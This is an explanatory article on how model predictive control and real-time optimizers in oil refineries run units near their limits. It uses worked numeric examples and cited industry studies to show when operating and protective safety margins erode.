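# What decades of model predictive control in refineries show about optimizers eroding safety margins

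## What does an optimizing controller in a refinery do, and what counts as its safety margin?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a way of running an industrial process by computer, using a mathematical model of the plant. The controller uses the model to predict how temperatures, pressures and flows will respond to adjustments over the coming minutes or hours, and computes the sequence of adjustments with the best predicted result. It makes only the first adjustment, then reads the instruments again and repeats the calculation at the next interval. Engineers in industry developed the method in the 1970s, largely for oil refineries and power plants.

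A refinery usually earns more when its units run close to their limits, and much of an MPC controller's job is to keep them there. For about half a century, optimizers have therefore been pushing plants full of hot and flammable material toward their limits. Whether and how people have kept this under control matters for refineries and for newer controllers trained by reinforcement learning (RL). RL trains a control policy by trial and error to maximize a reward, and the resulting policy can be hard to inspect and can change every time someone retrains it. "Close to the limits" is ambiguous, though, because a single temperature in a refinery has several limits that serve different purposes.

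### The layers of control on a cat cracker

One refinery unit, the fluid catalytic cracker, or cat cracker, turns heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products. In its reactor, hot powdered catalyst breaks apart the oil's large molecules, which leaves a carbon deposit called coke on the catalyst. The catalyst then flows to a second vessel, the regenerator, where a blower supplies air to burn off the coke. The returning catalyst carries heat from the burning coke back to the reactor. Downstream, a compressor draws off the light gases. Almost any change to one part of the process affects another. More feed makes more product, but it also makes more coke, which needs more air to burn, and more gas for the compressor to handle. Changing the air supply changes the regenerator temperature, and too high a temperature ruins the catalyst and eventually weakens steel.

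*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the layers of control on such a unit, each slower than the one below. The bottom layer consists of simple feedback loops that act about once a second. One of them holds the feed flow at its setpoint by opening or closing a valve, and another does the same for air. MPC runs above them, about once a minute, and mostly adjusts their setpoints rather than the valves themselves. Feed flow and air flow are its manipulated variables (MVs), which it may adjust. Regenerator temperature and compressor load are among its controlled variables (CVs), which it must keep on target or within limits. A simulation published in 1988 used fresh feed, recycled oil and air as MVs, and the regenerator's bed temperature, flue gas temperature and flue gas composition as CVs.

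Real-time optimization (RTO) sits above MPC and works on a timescale of about an hour. It uses a more detailed model to find the most profitable steady operating point for the cracker, and MPC then calculates how to get there without breaking limits on the way. The top layer is a plant-wide calculation that runs about once a day and sets targets for each unit, including the cracker's feed rate.

Real refineries vary more than this description suggests. *MPC*, a practitioners' review by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, gives 30 seconds to 2 minutes as the usual MPC interval and treats RTO as optional. It also says that planning targets typically reach the operator as information, and the operator then decides what to enter. In many refineries, the "optimizer" therefore includes a human operator.

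The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from the layers of control. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts equipment down at a fixed trip point regardless of what those layers are computing.

### Six numbers for one temperature

Several people in the same refinery could give different correct answers about what "the limit" on the regenerator temperature is. The figures below are invented for illustration. Plants differ in the names and values of these limits, and sometimes in their order.

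| Level | What fixes it | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Operating point | The controller, minute by minute | 712 °C |
| Operator limit | The control-room operator, who types it in | 718 °C |
| Engineering limit | Process engineers, as the furthest the operator may go | 725 °C |
| Alarm | Engineers, to call the operator's attention | 730 °C |
| Trip | The SIS design, to force a shutdown | 745 °C |
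| Design limit | The vessel's designers | 760 °C |

Not every variable has all six. A limit on product quality, for example, needs no trip because making off-specification gasoline does not risk rupturing a vessel. The controller works with the operator limit, and for a CV such as this temperature it usually treats that limit as soft, meaning the calculation penalizes crossing it but allows it. Short excursions above 718 °C are therefore part of normal operation.

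The operating margin is the distance from the plant's current operating point to the operator limit, which is 6 degrees in this example. The protective margin is the distance from the operator limit to the point at which equipment is damaged or its contents escape. Nobody knows that point exactly, so the design limit is used instead, which gives a protective margin of 42 degrees. Margin erosion is a lasting reduction in either margin, whether deliberate or not.

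MPC uses up the operating margin by design. An operator adjusting feed, air and compressor by hand might keep the regenerator 15 degrees under the limit, because the temperature varies and there are other things to watch. A controller that steadies the temperature lets the refinery run it closer to the limit. Qin and Badgwell recount that the engineers who published the first MPC applications argued that steadier control earns little in itself, and that the money comes from moving the setpoint nearer to a constraint. So if data show a cracker running closer to its operator limit after MPC was installed, the controller is working as intended.

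The dispute is mostly about the protective margin, which the controller cannot change directly because it cannot enter a new operator limit. It can still affect that margin indirectly in at least two ways. One is that people may raise the limit because the plant now runs close to it all day and a few more degrees would be worth money. Suppose the operator moves the limit from 718 to 724 °C and the controller then raises the temperature to 718 °C. The operating margin (the distance to the operator limit) is still 6 degrees and the control-room display looks as healthy as before, but the protective margin has fallen from 42 degrees to 36.

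The margin can also shrink more slowly as hot steel ages. Higher temperatures speed up ageing, so years spent at 712 °C instead of 703 °C can bring the true damage point down toward the operator limit even if nobody changes a setting. How much this matters depends on the equipment and how often inspectors check it. Disabling an alarm or bypassing a trip leaves the 42-degree gap unchanged but removes one of the protections within it.

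### How limits got into the mathematics

In the 1960s, control theorists had a method called linear quadratic Gaussian control, which grew out of Rudolf Kalman's work and did well in aerospace. The process industries mostly did not adopt it. Their plants were nonlinear, expensive to model from first principles and different from one another, and many of their control engineers either did not know the theory or thought it impractical. The theory also generally left out constraints, which was a serious gap because, as two Shell engineers observed in 1980, the most economic operating point in these industries often lies where several constraints meet.

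Shell began using its own alternative in 1973. The first published account of MPC came from outside Shell. Richalet and colleagues presented a program called IDCOM at a conference in 1976 and in a journal article in 1978. They had applied it to a power-plant steam generator, a PVC plant and the column that separates a cat cracker's products. They said the controller on that column was worth $150,000 a year because it increased the flow of the light product. Shell's engineers described their method, dynamic matrix control (DMC), in papers published in 1979 and 1980. By then they had four applications running on cat cracker reactors and regenerators, and two more under way.

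These early programs handled limits with ad hoc fixes. In Shell's cracker application, when the predicted value of a manipulated variable came close enough to an absolute limit, the software added an equation to the model to push it back. In 1983 Shell's engineers published a cleaner approach that posed the control problem as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization that minimizes a squared error subject to inequalities. Each limit became an inequality, and the controller could predict a violation and adjust to avoid it.

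A disturbance can make it impossible to satisfy every constraint at once. A version of the controller described in 1988 let engineers rank the hard constraints by priority, so that the controller could give up the less important ones first. This kind of ranking spread through commercial products in the following decade.

It is hard to establish how widely refineries adopted this technology. Qin and Badgwell surveyed vendors beginning in mid-1999 and counted more than 4,600 applications, over twice the number in their survey about five years earlier. Refining made up 67% of the applications that vendors had classified by industry. The vendors reported their own numbers and decided what counted as an application. One application might control a single variable, while the largest, at an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. A car-engine controller sold in thousands of copies could count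 once. The total excluded controllers that oil and chemical companies had built or installed themselves.

No comparable count from 2020 or later seems to be public. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) used the 2003 survey to show how widely MPC is used. It also reported a 2018 questionnaire answered by 66 members of an international committee on industrial control, 62% of whom rated MPC's current impact as high, well ahead of robust, adaptive or nonlinear control. A practitioner interviewed for Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* put refineries and petrochemical plants together at about 60% of installations. *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* (Badgwell and Qin, 2014) also named refining and chemical plants as the places where the technology had found most acceptance.

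The record is large, and refining dominates it, but an installed controller is not necessarily in use. Darby and colleagues found that success varied across the industry, with some companies repeatedly deploying MPC well and others failing to. Nobody can convert 4,600 applications into years spent near a limit, the figure needed to judge whether the practice is safe per year of exposure.

### Migration and drift

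The worry that pressure for efficiency erodes safety began with people, before anyone applied it to learning machines. Its best-known statement is in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which an error or an accident may follow. Management steadily pushes work away from economic failure, and people find ways of working that take less effort. Work also varies from day to day, which Rasmussen likened to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Under both pressures, this random movement very likely becomes a systematic migration toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Layered defences make the migration harder to notice,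 because breaching one layer has no visible effect. From the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrügge and Chernobyl, Rasmussen concluded that each disaster was the end of a long migration rather than a coincidence of independent errors.

Snook's *Friendly Fire* describes a related mechanism called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The book examines an accident in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, although a radar aircraft was controlling both flights. In practical drift, a local shortcut works, and people repeat it until it feels like the rule. Snook concluded that everyone had behaved much as one would have expected. Unlike Rasmussen's migration, practical drift can start without cost pressure. Refinery examples might include a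 temporary operator limit that nobody ever sets back, or a required review of limit changes that now consists only of a signature.

Neither author was writing about MPC, and Rasmussen's argument can be used both to criticize and to defend it. He argued that people tend to adapt to extra margin and use it up, so he thought it more promising to make the boundary explicit and visible and let people learn to cope near it than to widen the margin. He even allowed that running close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping excessive margins that decay unpredictably. A controller that holds a regenerator just under a written limit looks rather like what he recommended.

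The written number is the operator limit, and the damage point is still as hard to see as before. Once the temperature reaches 718 °C, the cost pressure shifts to whoever has the authority to change that limit. This shift is an inference from Rasmussen's model, which has thin support for a claim this general. He built it largely from accidents, without a matching sample of organizations that faced the same pressures and did not drift toward unsafe operation. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the behavior he described in a simulation, which shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how strong it is in a working refinery.

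### What would count as evidence

As a testable claim, "the drift is manageable" means that people can let an optimizer use up the operating margin for decades without losing the protective margin. The most direct evidence would be a record of every change to the operator limit on the regenerator, at a few dozen crackers, since MPC went into service. If limits came down as well as up, and the increases followed an engineering study, that would support the claim. Limits that only loosened, with reviews that came late or never, would count heavily against it.

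Records of how often the temperature reached the trip point, before and after MPC and in similar units without it, would also help, as would inspectors' findings on the steel. More frequent trips, or faster damage at settings that everyone believed to be safe, would show that the protective margin had shrunk even if no setting had changed.

Some facts that people might cite are weak evidence about whether MPC erodes safety margins. Profits show only that the operating margin shrank, which both sides accept. A clean accident record is weaker evidence than it looks, because major accidents are rare at any one site and because, as Rasmussen argued, layered defences can decay for years with no visible effect. An accident at a plant with MPC would not settle the question unless investigators could trace the loss of safety margin to the controller pushing the plant toward its limit.

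Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because an MPC project includes repairs to existing equipment. Darby and colleagues describe an initial survey in which engineers list the sticking valves and faulty instruments that need fixing before testing can continue. Those repairs might well make a cracker safer in the year it gets MPC. Companies that deploy MPC successfully may also be the ones that maintain their trips and review their limits, in which case a good safety record would owe as much to the company's practices as to the controller.

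No public investigation or statistic was designed to separate these things. Plant owners keep the records of limit changes, and outsiders mostly see them after an accident, which leaves out the plants where the limits held.

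## Why does the optimizer run the plant at its limits, and does it keep pushing?

At each interval, before an MPC controller plans its adjustments, it solves a small optimization problem to set a target for each variable. This steady-state step ignores how quickly the plant responds and calculates only where the variables would settle. Its inputs are the current limits, a table of how far each CV eventually moves when an MV moves by one unit, and a set of prices or weights. The rest of the calculation plans how to reach the targets. If a cracker constantly runs at its operator limits, the steady-state step is usually the reason.

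### Why the answer lands on a corner

Suppose a cracker has two adjustable variables, feed rate F and reactor temperature T, both measured in invented units above some starting point. Each unit of feed earns 3 and each unit of temperature earns 2. Raising either one produces more gas, and the compressor can handle the gas only if F + T ≤ 10. The feed pump limits F to at most 7, the operators limit T to at most 5, and neither variable can go below zero. The controller maximizes 3F + 2T within these limits.

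Feed earns more, so F goes up to 7. That leaves room for 3 units of temperature before the compressor is full, so T goes to 3 and the profit is 27. On a graph, the permitted combinations form a five-sided shape with profits of 0, 21, 27, 25 and 10 at its corners. No point inside the shape or along an edge beats 27. When every unit of a variable earns as much as the last one, profit always rises in some direction until a limit blocks it, and then it usually rises along that limit until a second one blocks it. A problem with constant prices and straight-line limits is a linear program, and if it has a best answer, it has one at a corner. With two variables, that means two limits are in force at once, and a unit with twenty MVs can easily be at twenty limits.

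In *Question 49*, a transcript of a 2017 panel at AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, Darwin Logerot of the firm ProSys compared MPC to "driving at the edge of the ditch without falling in". He added that MPC can hold a unit near several limits at once, and closer to them than an operator working one loop at a time can.

The program also calculates how much profit would increase if each limit were raised by one unit. Engineers call this the limit's shadow price, or its Lagrange multiplier. If the compressor limit rises from 10 to 11, the best answer becomes F = 7, T = 4, and profit increases by 2 to 29, so the compressor's shadow price is 2. The feed pump's shadow price is 1, because raising its limit to 8 gives F = 8, T = 2 and a profit of 28. The temperature limit's shadow price is zero because T is only 3, which is below the limit.

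These prices hold only over a range. Once the compressor limit reaches 12, T has risen to 5 and more compressor capacity is worth nothing. The price of the temperature limit, which was zero, is now 2 per unit. So a refinery that buys a bigger compressor may find that its profit is now restricted by a temperature limit that nobody minded before.

Some controllers solve a quadratic program instead, in which each extra unit of a variable can add less profit than the one before. Heat might work this way because an overheated reactor cracks gasoline into gas. If the profit is 3F + 2T − T²/2, the best temperature is 2. Feed still goes to 7, but F + T is now 9, so the compressor has spare capacity. Depending on the objective, the optimum can be at a corner, partway along an edge or in the middle of the permitted region. Optimizing requires running at the limits when prices are constant, as they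 nearly are in many refinery objectives, but not in general.

### Shadow prices on a working column

Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, calculated these prices for the column that separates a cat cracker's products at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. A Honeywell controller with 47 variables runs the column. The researchers reproduced the controller's steady-state step as a quadratic program and fed it 48 hours of hourly plant data.

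The column had 58 limits, a high and a low one for each of 19 CVs and 10 MVs. At the hour the paper examines in detail, eight of them were active, meaning that they were holding the solution back. One of the eight belonged to a CV that was already past its soft limit, and the researchers left it out. They ranked the other seven by Lagrange multiplier and compared each one with the value in the controller's technical documentation. Operators sometimes set a limit tighter than the documents allow, usually to steady the unit through a disturbance, and they can forget to put it back. (They occasionally loosen one, too.)

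Four of the seven limits were at their documented values. The other three were tighter, at 368 instead of 369, 316 instead of 326, and 191.5 instead of 195. Vargan and colleagues put the largest gap at 1.83%, although the gap between 316 and 326 is about 3%. Their tool recommends returning all three to their documented values. Over the two days, the operator had kept one of them tight for 12 hours and then restored it. The researchers thought the other two needed a closer look.

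This case shows that the pull toward limits is uneven. At that hour, 50 of the 58 limits made no difference, and a few had very large multipliers. The case does not show how close the column came to its maximum profit, because the multipliers are in the units of the controller's cost function. Two of them were exactly 9,999.0, which looks more like a penalty weight that somebody typed in than a market value.

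The three most expensive limits, with multipliers of roughly 24 million, 21 million and 810,000, were among those at their documented values, and the tool recommended keeping them there. It treats the documented values as final, but someone could use the same ranked list to argue for changing them. A multiplier measures what a limit costs, regardless of whether the limit protects a vessel or is left over from last month's pump repair. Vargan and colleagues report that the Slovnaft refinery uses the procedure, so its staff can see which limits cost the most.

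### What makes the target move again

As long as nothing changes, the controller gets the same answer to the two-variable example, F = 7 and T = 3, whether it solves it again a minute later or ten years later. (When two corners tie for the best profit, the software may alternate between them, but it goes no further.) A regenerator that ran at 703 °C under manual control, went to 712 °C when MPC arrived and stayed there for twenty years has lost operating margin only once, and that reduction is what the refinery paid for.

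An optimizer drifts only if an input to its calculation keeps changing and the changes add up in one direction. Moving to a fixed boundary doesn't meet that definition, so the worry that an optimizer "keeps pushing" is mostly about its inputs.

The most obvious input is the limit itself. If someone raises the compressor limit from 10 to 11, T goes from 3 to 4 over the next few intervals, and the controller treats the new corner as it treated the old one. It has no record that the limit was 10. Whether limits tend to rise over the years depends on the people who edit them.

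Price changes can make the target jump even when no one changes a limit. In the example, raising the value of a unit of temperature from 2 to 2.9 does not move the target. At 3.1 the best corner becomes F = 5, T = 5, so feed drops by two units and the temperature goes to its limit. Prices go down as well as up, and every corner lies within the limits, so price changes alone can change which limits the plant runs at but cannot move it past any of them.

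Stale prices cause more mundane problems. Eric Légaré of Andeavor's Martinez refinery told the AFPM panel about a crude unit where the controller was cutting back on stripping steam to save natural gas, while the refinery wanted more steam to recover more gasoil. He also described a case in which prices do affect a margin, the remaining life of a catalyst. When diesel prices spike, a refinery may want to draw a heavier cut, and the heavier material wears out the catalyst in the next unit downstream. He advised having engineers first check whether the catalyst would last until the planned shutdown, but acknowledged that the profit is sometimes large enough to pay for an unplanned shutdown and new catalyst. In that case people use up the margin deliberately, at a known cost, and the result is less serious than a vessel failure.

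Model updates are another source of movement. As Qin and Badgwell observe, a unit's behavior changes with operating conditions and as its catalyst ages, so a model that fitted last year may not fit now. MPC makes a small correction at every interval. If it predicted 716 °C and the thermometer reads 714, it subtracts the 2-degree difference, or bias, from its later predictions and finds 2 degrees of extra room. (Retraining a learned policy can change far more than a bias.)

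This works well as long as the thermometer is right. If it drifts until it reads 5 degrees low, the controller will hold the real temperature 5 degrees higher than before, and the display will look the same. In the regenerator example, with an operator limit of 718 °C and a design limit of 760 °C, the protective margin falls from 42 degrees to 37 although nobody has changed a setting. An operator with a bad thermometer has the same problem, but one who habitually stays 15 degrees under the limit has more room for error, and MPC replaces that habit with running at the limit.

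### Better control and smaller back-off

Steadier control gives people a reason to move the target closer to the limit, even when the limit, the prices and the model haven't changed. No controller holds a temperature perfectly constant, so engineers keep the average below the limit by a distance called the back-off. They commonly set the back-off at three times the variable's measured standard deviation, σ. With a limit of 100 and a σ of 2, the average is 94. If a better controller halves σ to 1, the average can rise to 97.

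*Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem* (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2022) shows that the money lost by backing off from a limit equals the size of the back-off multiplied by the limit's shadow price. With a limit of 100 and a shadow price of 2, running at an average of 94 loses 12 and running at 97 loses 6, so moving from 94 to 97 gains 6.

Confair and Berrios-Soto, a former control engineer at LyondellBasell's Houston refinery and a marketing manager at the software vendor, reported in 2025 that a new optimizer there coordinated several units and reduced the variation in product quality. All the diesel tanks then ran closer to specification, none went off-specification, and the refinery made 2% more ultra-low-sulfur diesel from naphtha and gasoil. The limits were on properties such as sulfur content and flash point, so a mistake usually meant reworking a tank of diesel.

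When a limit protects equipment, running closer to it can reduce safety even if the temperature crosses it no more often in ordinary operation. If the temperature is normally distributed, it is over the limit about 0.1% of the time both at an average of 94 with a σ of 2 and at an average of 97 with a σ of 1. But σ measures only ordinary variation, and an unusual upset that adds 5 units takes the temperature to 99 in the first case and 102 in the second. And if a valve starts sticking and σ goes back up to 2 while the average stays at 97, the temperature will be over the limit about 7% of the time until someone notices.

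Each improvement in control is thus a reason to run closer to the limit, and there is no equally regular reason to move back. This comes closest to the one-way movement that people fear, but it has an end. However steady the control becomes, the average can't pass 100 without routinely crossing the limit, so the plant can give up at most the 6 units it began with in this way. Edited limits and faulty measurements are the inputs that can reduce the protective margin, and they can do so repeatedly, with no such stopping point.

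### How real-time optimization finds its targets

RTO, the slower layer above MPC, solves a similar problem with a much more detailed model and can go wrong in more ways. Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, studied two commercial RTO packages on crude oil distillation units at two Brazilian refineries. Most of their numbers come from one package, which used a model of about 100,000 equations and ran 1,000 times in three months.

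The model describes a plant that has settled down, so the software first checks that the plant is steady. On this unit it checked 28 flows and temperatures and required a certain share of them to pass. The statistical test compares how much a signal changes from one reading to the next with how much it varies over the whole period. If the readings creep slowly in one direction, the total variation is large compared with the individual steps, and the signal fails. The package also let users enter a tolerance that made the test easier to pass. Over 23 days, one group of eight signals almost never passed the original test but almost always passed with the users' tolerances. Câmara and colleagues decline to say which version was right, because the right setting would be the one that leads RTO to the plant's true optimum, and nobody knows where that is.

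The next step, data reconciliation, deals with conflicting instrument readings. For example, the meters may show 100 tonnes an hour entering a column and 103 leaving it. The software adjusts the readings, each within its expected error, until they balance. It also fits the model's parameters, which nobody measures directly, such as how well a heat exchanger is working or what is in the crude oil. Both packages do this by minimizing the sum of squared differences between measured and predicted values, with more weight on the more reliable instruments. They use each measurement's average over a recent window, typically an hour.

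In the Brazilian data, this step converged in only 59.7% of the runs, and some of the estimates from those runs were hard to believe. Eleven of the parameters described the boiling range of the crude oil. The oil in the feed tanks changed about once a week, but the estimates for many of these parameters commonly shifted by as much as 20% between consecutive runs, about an hour and a half apart.

RTO then uses the fitted model to search for the most profitable steady operating point within the limits. The median improvement it predicted was 0.01%. Câmara and colleagues compared the profit at the start of each run with the profit the previous run had predicted, and the median difference was negative. Both figures come from RTO's own model, so neither is a measured profit. Still, the typical run seems to have adjusted a large distillation unit for a gain too small to distinguish from noise.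 The paper does not report whether the targets crept in one direction over the three months, which is the most important question for margin erosion.

The last step is to decide whether to use the answer. Installations differ, but the software commonly checks that the plant is still steady and that each target is within its permitted range. Many systems also cap how far a target may move in one cycle, which limits how fast the target moves but not how far it can move over many cycles. A target that can rise by only 1 degree an hour can still rise by 24 degrees in a day if every run raises it by the full amount.

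Kaufmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Optimization for a Multi-Reactor Polymerization Process*, describe a cautious version of this step at the plastics maker Borouge International. Their software keeps calculating targets at all times but sends them to the MPC controllers only when the plant is at or near steady state. In the first plant to get the system, it ran in advisory mode for several weeks so that engineers could check its targets. Operators can switch it off at any time.

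### When the model is wrong

An RTO target can meet every limit in the model but exceed one in the plant. Suppose the model predicts that the compressor load is 2u, where u is the feed rate, and the limit on the load is 100. RTO will set the target at u = 50. If the real load is 2.4u − 10, a feed rate of 50 gives a load of 110.

Whether the compressor load then exceeds its limit depends on which layer includes that limit. If the load is one of MPC's controlled variables, MPC measures it and holds the feed rate below RTO's target as the load approaches 100. If the limit exists only in the RTO model, perhaps because no instrument measures the variable, neither layer will stop the load from reaching 110.

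Refitting the parameters does not always help. *Overview and Classification of online process optimization approaches*, by Skogestad, Jäschke and Krishnamoorthy, gives the example of a model that leaves out a chemical reaction, which no choice of parameters can restore. Pannocchia's *Steady-state Real-Time Optimization* works through a textbook reactor whose model omits one of the chemicals, so the model's best operating point only approximates the real reactor's.

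Modifier adaptation avoids this by correcting the optimization problem instead of the model. The simplest correction is a bias. At u = 50 the plant's load is 110 and the model's is 100, so RTO adds 10 to its prediction and solves again with 2u + 10 ≤ 100. The new target is 45, where the real load is 98. The gap between plant and model is now 8, which gives a target of 46 and a load of 100.4. The next target is 45.8, with a load of 99.92, and the sequence converges to about 45.83, where the real load is 100.

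A second correction deals with the slope. The real load rises by 2.4 for each unit of feed and the model's by 2, so RTO adds 0.4 × (u − 50) as well. The limit becomes 2u + 10 + 0.4(u − 50) ≤ 100, and the next target is 45.83 straight away. In general, if g(u) is the model's version of a limit and u_k is the current operating point, the corrected version is

g(u) + ε + λ(u − u_k) ≤ 0

where ε is the measured gap between plant and model at u_k and λ is the difference between their slopes. (This λ is a correction, and has nothing to do with the shadow price, for which engineers often use the same letter.) RTO corrects the profit function in the same way, so that the model agrees with the plant about which direction pays. If the process converges, it converges on the plant's true optimum even though the model is still wrong.

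The guarantee applies to the operating point where the plant finally settles and ensures little about the points before it. In the example, the plant spent one cycle at 110 and another at 100.4 before settling. Modifier adaptation also removes errors that happened to be on the safe side. A model that overestimates compressor load accidentally keeps the plant below its real limit, and correcting that error would let the optimizer use up the margin.

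Measuring the plant's true slopes is the hard part, because someone has to change one variable, wait for the plant to settle, measure the result, and repeat this for every other variable. *Use of Transient Measurements for Static Real-Time Optimization*, a paper from the Swiss university EPFL, points out that waiting after every change can make convergence rather slow. Câmara and colleagues say that methods that depend on such experiments are virtually absent from industry. In *Steady-state Real-time Optimization Using Transient Measurements on an Experimental Rig*, Matias, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) addressed the wait rather than the slope measurements. Their method updates the parameters continuously, without checking for steady state, and did about as well economically as an optimizer with a fully dynamic model. They tested it on a laboratory rig, which is much more forgiving than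 a refinery.

### How much refineries have used it

Nobody seems to have published figures for how many RTO systems companies have installed, kept running and abandoned. Oil & Gas Journal's *Real-time optimization for refining* put the total at about 100 large refining applications, compared with 5,000 applications of advanced control. The article is undated, but it describes the move from minicomputers to personal computers as recent, so its numbers are old. Even then, refiners often got more from using the models in offline studies than from using them to run the plant.

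Darby, Nikolaou, Jones and Nicholson published the most cited review of real-time optimization (RTO) in 2011. According to Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, it concluded that the wait for steady state was a fundamental limit on RTO. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad wrote in 2022 that industry uses RTO less than its economic promise would suggest. Skogestad and colleagues had earlier listed ethylene furnaces and "some refinery applications" as the places where it had caught on.

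Their explanations are mostly about upkeep. Detailed models are expensive to build, they go out of date, and the calculations sometimes fail to converge. Companies without specialists to look after all this often end up switching the application off. Jeremy Theiss of Marathon Petroleum also told the AFPM panel that the hurdle was the people needed to maintain RTO. His company had also struggled with the idea of an online optimizer "fighting against" the model its planners use.

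RTO can also conflict with MPC. Charles Cutler, who helped to invent dynamic matrix control at Shell, blamed this conflict for much of the disappointment with RTO. In *RTO has not Realized its Potential Due to Conflict with MPC* (2014), he and two co-authors, Golden and Johnston, argued that it makes no sense to have two optimizers with different models working on the same problem. In their experience, the conflict routinely left MPC's linear program with limits it could not all satisfy at once, and as the software dropped the less important ones, the solution flip-flopped and made the plant unstable. Cutler's company was offering a solution, so he stood to gain from this diagnosis, but he had also worked on these systems since 1963.

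None of these papers reports that companies abandoned RTO because it had pushed a plant into danger. This is weak reassurance, because the papers are about economics and computation and may not have covered safety.

Some refiners report success with RTO. ExxonMobil says in *Real-Time Optimization* (2022) that its patented version has allowed it to optimize whole sites. *APC advances FCC unit performance at Pemex Deer Park refinery* (Abokor and Wicmandy, 2024) reports that one new system has replaced a separate MPC and RTO on the Texas refinery's cat cracker, but it gives no measured results. Such mergers make RTO even harder to count, because a refinery can stop having an "RTO system" and still be optimizing. On the available evidence, the simpler optimizer inside MPC probably kept refineries near their limits for most of the decades they have operated there, with RTO a less common and less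 reliable addition.

Counting only the systems that are switched on may also understate their effect. Borouge International's second RTO went into a polyethylene plant in 2025. People had traditionally run one of the plant's reactors conservatively. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the RTO cut catalyst use without breaking any quality or safety constraint. They also report that operators have since adopted its suggestions as their normal targets, and that the plant now runs closer to its economic optimum even when RTO is not in control.

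## What happens when the limits cannot all be met?

An optimizer can look for the most profitable settings only if some settings satisfy every limit. Suppose one valve supplies cooling water to both a reactor and a column. The reactor needs a flow of at least 5 to stay below its temperature limit, while a flow above 6 cools the column so much that its pressure falls below the minimum. Any flow from 5 to 6 is acceptable. Then hotter feed arrives, and the reactor needs at least 8. The column still needs 6 or less, so no flow satisfies both limits, and control engineers call the problem infeasible.

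*Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling* (Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues, 2001) lists disturbances, operator intervention, modelling errors and plant failures as reasons that a controller may be unable to meet all its limits. Losing a valve matters because each MV that is free to move can hold about one CV at a limit. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues) reports that the controller on the cat cracker at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 64 CVs and only 44 inputs, some of which it can measure but not move. Having fewer inputs than CVs usually works, because many of the CVs are between their limits and need no attention. But when a valve sticks or is already fully open, the controller has one fewer way to act, and a CV that it was holding at a limit may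 go past that limit.

Infeasibility can also occur when an operator tightens a limit and forgets to restore it. If the column's pressure limit still allows a flow of only 4, the two limits conflict even on an ordinary day when the reactor needs only 5.

### Hard and soft limits

The calculation may cross a soft limit at a penalty, but it may never cross a hard limit. MPC products generally put hard limits on MVs because the controller sets those variables itself and can always keep a valve between closed and fully open.

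A hard limit on a CV is riskier because a large disturbance can make the limit impossible to meet. The calculation then has no solution, so the controller has no move to send. A backup controller has to take over, as *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains.

Hard limits on CVs can also destabilize processes that first respond in the wrong direction. When cold water enters a boiler's steam drum, bubbles in the hot water collapse, so the level falls before it rises. Suppose the level is slightly above a hard upper limit and the controller must bring it down by the next interval. The only move that works quickly enough is to add more water. That water soon raises the level further, so the controller has to add even more, and its moves keep growing. One remedy in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*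 is to change which part of the prediction the limit applies to. If the controller may ignore the limit for the first few minutes, it can cut the water and wait for the level to fall.

For these reasons engineers use hard limits on CVs sparingly. Only three of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed offered them in the step that plans the moves. Vargan and colleagues report that the CVs on the Slovnaft refinery's column have no hard upper limits, which makes it easier to find a solution. The controller there works to keep CVs below soft upper limits, but no value is strictly ruled out, so any absolute barrier has to come from equipment outside the controller.

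Soft limits ensure that the calculation has an answer, though not necessarily a good one. The standard techniques cannot ensure that the controlled plant is stable, as Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014) point out in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control With Robust Stability Guarantees*. Engineers usually decide how soft to make a limit by trial and error, according to *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance of Model Predictive Controllers*.

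### Why rankings replaced a single set of weights

If both limits in the cooling example are soft, the controller has to decide how far to break each of them. Suppose every unit of flow below 8 puts the temperature 1 unit over its limit, and every unit above 6 puts the pressure 1 unit under. A controller that penalizes the squares of the two violations equally minimizes

(8 − u)² + (u − 6)²

The answer is u = 7, which breaks both limits by 1. That compromise may be acceptable if both limits concern product quality, but it is a poor one if overheating could wreck the reactor and low pressure would only spoil some gasoline.

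Giving temperature a larger weight moves the flow closer to 8, the value that meets the temperature limit, but no finite weight gets it there. A weight of 9 against 1 moves the flow to 7.8, and 99 against 1 moves it to 7.98. If the controller instead ranks the temperature limit above the pressure limit, it sets the flow to 8, which meets the temperature limit and breaks the pressure limit by 2.

| Rule | Flow u | Temperature limit broken by | Pressure limit broken by |
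|---|---|---|---|
| Equal squared penalties | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature weighted 9 to 1 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Temperature ranked first | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Pressure ranked first | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Penalizing the violations themselves rather than their squares avoids this problem. The flow then goes to 8 as soon as temperature has the larger weight. But the result depends heavily on the units of measurement. Suppose each unit of flow above 6 puts the pressure 5 kilopascals under its minimum, while each unit below 8 puts the temperature 1 degree over its maximum. With a penalty of 2 per degree and 1 per kilopascal, the total penalty is 10 at a flow of 8 and 4 at a flow of 6. The controller chooses 6 and lets the reactor overheat, even though someone looking at the weights would think temperature had priority.

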